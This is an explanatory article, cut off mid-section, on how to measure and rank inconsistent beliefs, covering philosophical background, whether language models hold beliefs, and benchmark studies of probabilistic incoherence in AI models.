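# Consistency of belief sets in AI systems and how to rank inconsistent beliefs

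## What does it mean for a set of beliefs to be inconsistent?

A set of beliefs is inconsistent when the beliefs cannot all be true. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not has inconsistent beliefs, though most real conflicts take more steps to find. Philosophers have long studied such conflicts, and computer scientists began studying them when they needed to keep databases usable despite contradictory entries.

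Consistency now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people rely on language models to answer questions. These models, which power systems such as ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to give true answers, and they can also train it not to contradict itself, but it isn't obvious how much training for one improves the other. It also isn't obvious how to compare two models, or two people, when both have many true beliefs and a few that contradict each other.

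### Consistency and coherence

A belief set is the collection of statements that a person or system accepts as true. It is consistent if all of those statements could be true together. Only beliefs held at the same time count, so someone who thinks in March that a bridge is safe and in April that it is unsafe has changed their mind and does not have inconsistent beliefs.

Checking beliefs two at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a traveller believes that the Leeds train leaves before the York train, that the York train leaves before the Hull train, and that the Hull train leaves before the Leeds train. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Logicians call such a group a minimal inconsistent subset, which means that its members conflict but removing any one of them resolves the conflict. *Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency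 Measurement* (2023) describes a conflict that needs three statements as more "hidden", with reason, since a hundred beliefs make 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three. Some conflicts involve far more than three beliefs.

Many beliefs come in degrees. A forecaster may think rain is likely without believing outright that it will rain. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 to 1, and credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives three basic axioms: no credence is negative, a statement that must be true has credence 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

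Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Exactly one of these will happen, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5. If this person treats credences as fair prices, a bookmaker can charge them 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay out, so the person spends $1.50 to get $1 back, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

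### Why classical logic cannot rank inconsistent sets

It seems natural to say that some inconsistent belief sets are worse than others. Classical logic, the standard system that mathematicians use, has no room for this, because in it a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. The derivation is short:

1. Paris is in France.
2. So either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true if one side is.)
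3. But Paris is not in France.
4. So the moon is made of cheese. (That is the only side left.)

Any other statement could replace the one about cheese. Logicians call this explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century.

In belief revision, the study of how beliefs should change, a "belief set" usually contains the statements a person accepts and everything that follows from them. Because a contradiction entails every statement (explosion), two people with different contradictions end up with the same belief set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) points out that the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language. The list of accepted statements alone is called a "belief base", and there are many different inconsistent belief bases. Comparing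 inconsistent beliefs therefore has to start from the belief base.

Thimm's *On the Expressivity of Inconsistency Measures (Extended Abstract)* gives two lists of beliefs in symbols, which can be illustrated with beliefs about a shop. One person believes that the shop opens on Sundays, that it sells bread or milk, that it neither opens on Sundays nor sells bread, and that it takes cards. Another believes that it opens on Sundays, that it doesn't, that it sells bread, and that it doesn't. In classical logic, anything follows from either list. Yet only two of the four beliefs in the first list clash, while every belief in the second is part of a clash. Thimm judges the second list more inconsistent, which seems right.

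A common way to measure how much information a set of statements carries is to look at the possible situations in which all of them hold. An inconsistent set has no such situations, so there is nothing to count. But Hunter and Konieczny's *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information* notes that inconsistent databases do not all carry zero information. If a taxpayer claims six children on one form and none on another, the two entries together are useful to a fraud investigator.

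In practice, people don't infer every possible statement from a contradiction. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom had electrons orbiting the nucleus without radiating energy, while Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, implied that they must radiate. Physicists used the theory without accepting arbitrary conclusions from it. Some logics also allow contradictions without making every statement follow. A test that returns only "consistent" or "inconsistent" discards differences that are useful for comparing belief sets.

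### Truth is a separate matter

Consistency is about how well beliefs fit with one another, while truth is about how well each belief fits the world, so a set of beliefs can have either one without much of the other.

Someone might believe that Canberra is in New Zealand, that New Zealand is in Europe, and that Canberra is in Europe. These beliefs are consistent, and the third follows from the other two, but all three are false.

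An inconsistent set can consist almost entirely of true beliefs, as the paradox of the preface shows. After careful research, an author publishes a book of 300 claims and believes each of them. The author also knows that books of this size always contain mistakes, and so believes that at least one of the claims is false. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true, but if the book contains exactly one mistake, 300 of them are. The conflict is also very hard to spot, because it involves all 301 beliefs, and removing any one of them leaves a consistent set.

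If every belief in a set is true, the set is consistent, since the actual world is a situation in which all the beliefs hold. An inconsistent set must therefore contain at least one false belief, but it may contain only one, while a consistent set can consist entirely of false beliefs. A score based only on consistency would rank the traveller lost in New Zealand above the author.

The author seems even more reasonable when we consider degrees of belief. Suppose the author has credence 0.99 in each of the 300 claims and treats them as independent. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the author's credence that at least one is false should be about 0.95. These credences are coherent. But under a rule called the Lockean thesis, one should believe any claim whose credence is above some threshold, say 0.9. An author who follows this rule will believe all 300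 claims and also believe that at least one of them is false, which is inconsistent. Some philosophers blame the rule, but the example shows why the consistency of yes-or-no beliefs and the coherence of credences need separate treatment.

### In what sense a language model has beliefs

All of this assumes a believer, and whether a language model is one depends on what counts as a belief. The least demanding definitions refer only to behaviour. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ask only whether a model endorses a statement, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. "Endorses" here means that the output presents the statement as true, and it assumes nothing about what the model intends.

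Inferring a model's beliefs from its outputs works until the outputs disagree. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that it is easy to catch a model asserting one thing and then its opposite. If the model only talks and never acts, it is unclear what evidence should settle which assertion is its real belief. The method used to get a belief out of a model can also change which belief it appears to hold.

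*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a more demanding behavioural test. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model with a single hidden number per case, representing the language model's degree of belief, and used some of the answers to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about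 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

This is decent evidence that capable models have something that works like a belief. All 16 questions in a case depend on the same unknown, so the result shows that one degree of belief underlies a model's answers to many phrasings. It doesn't show whether the model's beliefs about different matters are consistent with each other.

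Judging whether a set of beliefs is consistent also requires deciding which answers belong together. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before them. If a researcher pools answers from separate conversations, the "belief set" may therefore contain combinations of beliefs that the model never held in any one conversation.

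Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think behaviour is too thin a basis, since models can't collect on bets and may not have preferences. They propose to look inside, at the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence, for something that marks the sentence as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such an internal representation belief-like:

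- **Accuracy.** It should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should come close to obeying logic or the probability axioms, give the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and extend to compound sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
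- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

All four criteria come in degrees, and all four are needed because none is enough alone. For example, a method that other researchers had chosen for accuracy was right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which showed that it wasn't detecting truth.

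Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one of them, so a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. However, coherence alone doesn't show that a representation tracks truth, because "most Westerners believe this sentence" or "this sentence is true in some imaginary world" could follow an equally neat logical pattern. There is some evidence against uniformity, the idea that a model represents truth the same way across different kinds of sentences. Researchers have found that the internal direction marking truth differs even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Testing use, or whether the model relies on the representation to produce its output, requires an experiment. If someone pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood,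 and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

### Which models ought to be coherent

A model can lack coherence without being irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational, which means falling short of the norms of rationality, from being arational, which means that the norms don't apply. For example, a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

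Their argument starts from the idea that a belief is supposed to be true. A false belief that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is defective just because it is false, whereas merely imagining that you are the head chef is not defective for being false. In a model that has only gone through pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, the internal states are supposed to predict text well, and a state that does so is not defective even if it misrepresents the world. The text comes from countless writers who contradict each other, so requiring coherence would work against this purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

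Fine-tuning can change this, because developers then reward some answers over others. If they reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so a norm of consistency then applies to those states too.

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement by asking the model whether it is true and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. In the simplest version, if "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the credence is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. This definition doesn't require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. To address whether they should, the paper uses a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose each credence is scored by its squared distance from the truth, with true as 1 and false as 0, so that lower totals are better. Credences of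 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.37 if it rains and 0.97 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which are coherent because they add up to 1, score 0.245 and 0.845, so they are closer to the truth in either case. Joyce showed that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

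Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not tie a model closely enough to the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer from a system's training goal how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth, at least in some areas, and a purely pre-trained model might likewise track the truth in order to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that a true and useful representation is a belief only if its purpose is to be true. This dispute is partly about what "belief" means. More important for training, an argument that a model ought to be coherent is not evidence that it will be. Even a model fine-tuned for truthfulness retains what it learned from contradictory text.

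### Can a system be too incoherent to have beliefs?

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis made coherence a precondition for having any beliefs at all, and Herrmann and Levinstein give their coherence condition a similar role. This is a problem for ranking inconsistent belief sets, because a system that contradicts itself badly enough may have no belief set to rank, rather than a very poor one.

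The objection that incoherent models have no beliefs is much weaker if coherence is a matter of degree. People are not perfectly coherent either, but we still say they have beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models it covers and proposes measuring how far they depart from formal coherence. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it can be useful to treat even their weaker models as having degrees of belief, though not probabilistic ones. A ranking can also be applied to the statements a model produces, which are true or false and consistent or inconsistent whether or not they express beliefs.

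The circularity is a bigger problem when it affects the measurements. Some methods for finding beliefs inside a model search for the most coherent internal pattern, so the coherence of the beliefs they find is partly a result of the search.

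## How inconsistent are the beliefs of present AI systems?

Researchers can avoid this circularity by asking a model related questions and comparing its answers, because this procedure doesn't favour coherent answers. The results for 2026 models vary widely. On one fairly hard test, the two most coherent models deviated from coherence by less than two percentage points on average. On a much simpler test, another model rejected both a statement and its negation two-fifths of the time, at least under one way of interpreting its answers.

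### Testing coherence without knowing the answers

Suppose a program gives a patient a 0.5 chance of having flu, a 0.4 chance of a cold and a 0.3 chance of an allergy, and the patient has exactly one of the three. These probabilities add up to 1.2, so they are incoherent whatever the diagnosis turns out to be. To find such errors in models, researchers write questions whose answers are logically linked, usually put each one to the model in a separate conversation so that it can't see its earlier answers, and check rules such as these:

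- The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, or P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- The probabilities over a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, add up to 1.
- If A implies B, then P(A) is no higher than P(B). Snow in Leeds can't be more probable than snow in England. This rule is known as monotonicity.

A model that gives each of the three diagnoses a probability of 1/3 for every patient would pass all of these checks, but its answers would be useless for diagnosis.

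In summer 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 did no better than chance at answering related questions consistently. GPT-4 exceeded 90 percent with prompting methods that used extra computation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models' probability judgments broke basic rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors.

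### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied such checks to two systems in September 2026. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a general language model that anyone can download. The test had 160 items: 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions with passages of evidence. In one pair, the first sentence is that routine screening for substance abuse will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and the second is that routine screening has no effect on preventing it. Exactly one of three labels applies to each pair: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

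For each of an item's three labels, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. Their tenth question was which label was right. Across all items, the questions gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

Qwen's beliefs were measured with two "readouts". The first-token readout compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, much as Hofweber and colleagues do. In the verbalized readout, the model writes down its probabilities. The violation for a pair is how far the sum of its two probabilities is from 1.

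| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Average sum of the two probabilities | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs under the first-token readout. It gave "the label is entailment" (meaning the second sentence follows from the first) an average probability of 0.11, and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. When the same model wrote out its probabilities, the mean violation fell by more than half, and the model became more likely to accept both statements than to reject both.

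The incoherence score of 0.293 therefore describes Qwen together with a readout, not Qwen's beliefs alone, and neither readout is clearly the right one. The first-token readout ignores everything after the first word. The verbalized readout is very coarse, with 70 percent of the written probabilities at either 0.95 or 0.05. Violations of the rule by more than 0.1 were less frequent with the verbalized readout than with Jev, but its violations were large when they occurred.

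A third kind of readout comes from probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used probes to estimate probabilities in 12 models. These probabilities typically needed an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062 to become coherent. The models and rules differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers also trained the probes on statements labelled as true, false or neither, which may account for some of this coherence.

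### Ruling out other explanations

A system can look incoherent, or more incoherent than another, for reasons that have little to do with its beliefs, such as noise. If its answers to the same question vary slightly each time, probabilities that should sum to 1 will not, even if its underlying judgments are coherent. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice, and the two answers differed by 0.012 on average. They calculated that this much noise would produce a violation of about 0.013 in a coherent system, a fifth of the violation they observed.

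A system can also look more coherent than another just because it gives more extreme probabilities. If it gives 0.99 to a statement and 0.03 to its negation, the sum misses 1 by only 0.02, and a system whose answers are always this extreme can't miss by much more unless it makes a gross error. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen on the 253 pairs where they gave similar probabilities to the statement without "not". Jev's violation was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token violation was 0.257, a gap as large as before.

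When Li and colleagues removed the labels that already meant something was false, Qwen's violation rose to 0.385, while Jev's fell slightly to 0.057. This suggests that Qwen's violation was not simply due to misreading statements like "the label is not contradiction", which are a kind of double negative.

The test had no control for ordinary rewording, which matters more for Jev than for Qwen. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event in this test, but Jev's probabilities for the two differed by 0.060 on average. This difference is about as large as Jev's violation of the negation rule, so part of that violation may be due to a general sensitivity to wording.

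Jev also did worse on other rules. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its average probability for a single label was 0.38, but coherent answers would average 1/3. This excess counts once in a negation pair and three times in a partition, so a system can nearly pass the negation check, which is the simplest, and still fail the slightly harder partition check. Qwen's first-token probabilities added up to only 0.71.

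Jev's violations averaged 0.142 where it was least sure of its answer and 0.018 where it was most sure, but Qwen's first-token violations were about as large when it was confident as when it wasn't. Qwen's pattern points more to a problem with how the first-token readout handles the opposite of a label than to real uncertainty. The word "not" was not the main cause, because the readout underestimated the probability of "either Y or Z" by even more than that of "not X".

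### What larger and newer models do

Li and colleagues tested one mid-sized language model with its reasoning switched off, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found far more consistent answers from a larger model. They asked GPT-5 how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states in the 2020 American election, and compared its answers with those of 553 people who had answered the same 78 questions shortly before the vote. The two candidates' chances in each state should add up to 1. People's answers missed that total by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. Since all answers were whole percentages, nearly every GPT-5 pair must have added up to exactly 100%.

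This result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, a setup meant to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could always see its answer to the first question of a pair when it answered the second. The questions also asked about the rival candidate winning, so they never tested an explicit negation such as "Trump does not win Ohio". Imannezhad and colleagues expected the memory window to have little effect, but they did not vary it.

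GPT-5 was less coherent when the questions combined two states. In 18.8 percent of these cases, it rated two results together as more likely than one of them alone, compared with 58.5 percent for people. Many of these questions came long after those about single states, so the model no longer had access to the answers it needed to match. This fits the suspicion that access to earlier answers helped the model stay coherent, but doesn't prove it.

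When models can't see their earlier answers, they can be inconsistent even about the chances of two opposite outcomes. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked 16 models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100 percent, but all 16 models missed that total, with averages ranging from 92 to 117 percent. The average was about 110 percent for GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, and about 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the description stated the probability outright, every model reported it correctly and the totals came to 100 percent.

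Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 "optimistic" and one below 100 "pessimistic". The totals are good evidence of incoherence but weak evidence of optimism, because the formula treats success and failure alike and so can't show which one a model overestimates. For example, a model that gives success 70 percent and failure 15 percent would count as pessimistic, even though it rates success as far more likely.

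They also tested whether five of the models gave probabilities that move steadily in one direction as evidence gets stronger. For example, a student's chance of passing should rise with hours of study. The models broke this rule in 27 to 47 percent of cases. The same models broke a better-known rule, that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, in at most 10 percent of cases.

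Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven more recent models in October 2026 on a rule that takes more work to apply, the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.7 and careless otherwise, and that the source's report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78, of being true. If it answers 0.70 when asked directly, it is incoherent. Potash asked each of these questions in a separate call, and the model had to estimate how likely the source was to be careful from the source's track record.

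GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. Their direct answers differed from the answers implied by their other probabilities by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, was the least consistent, with a gap at least three times as large on the scale that Potash used to compare models. The models had almost no trouble with simple checks, such as whether their probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. This is a better result than Cho and Koshiyama found a few months earlier. Newer models may be part of the reason, but Potash also gave the models evidence to reason from, whereas Cho and Koshiyama's everyday situations left models to guess.

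Potash's results also varied with the type of problem. Every model was close to coherent on standard problems that stated all the numbers and so amounted to arithmetic. The largest gaps came when the evidence used words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

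Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from lasting incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps often stayed on the same side of zero, so asking again would not fix them.

### Dutch-book tests

Most of these studies check one rule at a time. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) checked all the rules at once by calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each combination of ranges in a separate session, for a total of 14 questions.

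In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on each of them for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 ticket on the combination for 81.67 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bookmaker keeps about 3.3 cents. Over three $1 tickets, that is a profit of 0.011 per dollar staked. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence, because moving each of the three by 0.011 would make the first two add up to the third.

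The average profit that could be made against the 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, is older than several of the others, so newer models are not automatically more coherent. A model's coherence can also vary by subject. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, the chances of success and failure that GPT-OSS-120B gave added up to about 106 percent. Correcting this would require moving each answer by about three percentage points, more than ten times the adjustment its stock forecasts needed.

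Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed profit tenfold. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the question had a measurable effect, as did mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent. One of the largest effects came from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Such a remark could reduce coherence by pulling every answer towards 0.7, because the answers for an event and its opposite would then move towards a total of 1.4 instead of 1.

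Noise explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions together, however, almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could evidently produce coherent probabilities but did not when asked each question separately. GPT-5's near-perfect totals may have a similar cause. Jev's mean violation, by contrast, stayed at 0.064 when Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about an item in one request. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but this result suggests that Jev does not use one question in a request to answer another.

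### Do incoherent models make worse forecasts?

Among real models, the more coherent ones tend to be more accurate, though coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better). Ranking the 15 models by coherence and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91.

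Some of the models were trained on data from after the forecast dates. A model that had memorised how a stock moved would be both accurate and coherent, which could by itself create a correlation between the two. Large-scale memorisation seems unlikely, because all the Brier scores were between 0.197 and 0.216, and a model that had memorised the outcomes would score close to 0.

The link between consistency and accuracy depends on which rule one checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested ten rules on models of that time, using questions taken from prediction markets or generated from news articles. Even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models then available, broke the negation rule in more than half of the pairs, with violations at least as large as giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. But violations of this rule were a poor guide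 to accuracy. Across models, their correlation with the Brier score was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

A rule about conditional probability, that P(A) times the probability of B given A must equal P(A and B), did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The difference makes sense because a model can satisfy the negation rule without knowing anything, by answering 0.5 to every question. Those answers break the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

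More capable models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that scores on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting accuracy, lower than the correlations for the conditional rule. This suggests that consistency carries some information beyond general ability, though they tested only a small group of models. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to be more consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

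Incoherence can also show which of a single model's answers to distrust. In all seven models Potash tested, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which one. The direct answer was usually further off for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the answer pieced together from other probabilities was further off for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

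### Beliefs that shift during a conversation

All of these tests compare answers based on the same evidence. A long conversation gives a model new information, which may justify changing its beliefs, so *BeliefShift* (2026) tests separately for revisions that follow evidence and for drift under conversational pressure. Drift can occur even when nobody argues with the model. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also covers changes in a model's statements and actions after ordinary reading or research.

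Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, studied drift with a guessing game. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's choice differed from the previous turn's 43 percent of the time, although its yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other. When the target was an animal or another familiar thing, its choice changed 23 percent of the time.

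The models in this experiment are now old, and "drift" may be the wrong word for what they did. GPT-4o never wrote its choice down, so it may not have chosen a number, and may have picked a suitable one whenever someone asked. That would explain why the problem went away when the conversation included the chosen target. In either case, a record without contradictions does not show that the model has one stable belief.

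Changes also appear in models' internal representations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed scripted conversations, some of them role-play, to Google's Gemma model and tracked the internal pattern that separates factual from non-factual answers. The pattern stayed roughly the same for general knowledge questions. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it flipped, so that factual answers were now represented as non-factual. Gemma's beliefs may have changed, or the pattern may track what is true within the role-play, in which case it would be a poor measure of belief in such conversations.

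In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their beliefs as the text grows longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so that skill at finding the right answer could not affect the result. They found that size alone did not help a model keep its belief. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors.

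Conflict among a model's beliefs may help explain which ones change when challenged. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability* gives the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The paper scores each belief by how often the model still holds it when considering it together with another statement that the model doesn't reject. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that a model held equally strongly, those with lower scores changed more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

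## Does a reward for true answers favour consistent beliefs?

A truth reward scores each answer separately, so any gain in consistency is a side effect. In theory, this effect is limited for yes-or-no beliefs. If the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the reward for a right one, the reward discourages believing both a statement and its negation, but the best-scoring beliefs can still contain conflicts among larger sets of statements. In theory, the effect should be stronger for credences, because under a suitable score the best credences are always coherent, though a trained model can still fall well short of them.

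### When a belief is worth holding

Suppose someone gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores 0 on any statement they take no view on. Believing a statement with probability p then has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive if p is above W/(R + W) and negative if p is below it. To get the highest expected total, one should therefore believe the statements whose probability is at least

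t = W/(R + W).

At exactly t, believing and not believing are equally good. If R is 1 and W is 9, the threshold is 0.9.

Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, uses this scoring to work out which combinations of beliefs make sense for someone who cares only about truth. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, calls the threshold result the Easwaran-Dorst theorem, after Easwaran and the philosopher Kevin Dorst. The theorem gives a rationale for the Lockean thesis, because the threshold for belief follows from how heavily errors count.

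Someone who believes both A and not-A gains R points for the true belief and loses W for the false one, for a total of R − W. Believing neither scores 0. If W is greater than R, holding both beliefs loses points whichever one is true. If R is greater than W, it always gains points, so the scoring rewards contradictions. Easwaran excludes that case by assuming that W is at least as large as R.

The excluded case matters for AI because a common training reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so W is zero. Under this reward, a model that could submit any number of separate claims would score highest by asserting everything. In practice a question usually allows only one answer, so the reward favours the most probable one. The more probable answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model that always gave it would not affirm both a statement and its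 negation, except perhaps in a tie.

### The smallest conflict that can survive

Larger conflicts can survive even when errors are costly, but there is a limit on how small they can be. Suppose n beliefs cannot all be true. At least one of them is false however things turn out, so the expected number of false ones is at least 1. That expected number is also the sum of each belief's chance of being false. If every belief has a probability of at least t, each of these chances is at most 1 − t, and their sum is at most n(1 − t). So n(1 − t) must be at least 1, which means that

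n ≥ 1/(1 − t), or equivalently n ≥ 1 + W/R.

| Cost of an error, as a multiple of R | Threshold t | Fewest beliefs in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 |

A fair draw with ten tickets and one winner can produce a conflict of exactly this size. The first nine beliefs are that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on up to ticket 9. The tenth is that one of those nine tickets wins. Each belief has a probability of 0.9, but they cannot all be true.

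Raising the penalty for errors therefore removes conflicts among a few beliefs, which are the easiest to find, but leaves conflicts among many. The bound also assumes that the beliefs come from coherent probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities above 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, both can pass the threshold, and the model then contradicts itself directly.

### A lottery where inconsistency scores best

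In a lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 chance of losing. If R = 1 and W = 9, the threshold for belief is 0.9, so the rule is to believe of each ticket that it will lose. The rule is also to believe that one ticket will win, since that is certain. These 21 beliefs are inconsistent, but whichever ticket wins, 20 of them are true and one is false, so they score 20 − 9 = 11.

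There are several ways to become consistent, and all of them lower the expected score:

| Beliefs | Possible scores | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tickets lose; one ticket wins | 11 | 11 |
| Tickets 1 to 19 lose; one ticket wins | 20 or 10 | 10.5 |
| All 20 tickets lose; no view on whether one wins | 10 | 10 |
| Tickets 1 to 19 lose; one ticket wins; ticket 20 wins | 21 or 1 | 2 |
| One ticket wins | 1 | 1 |

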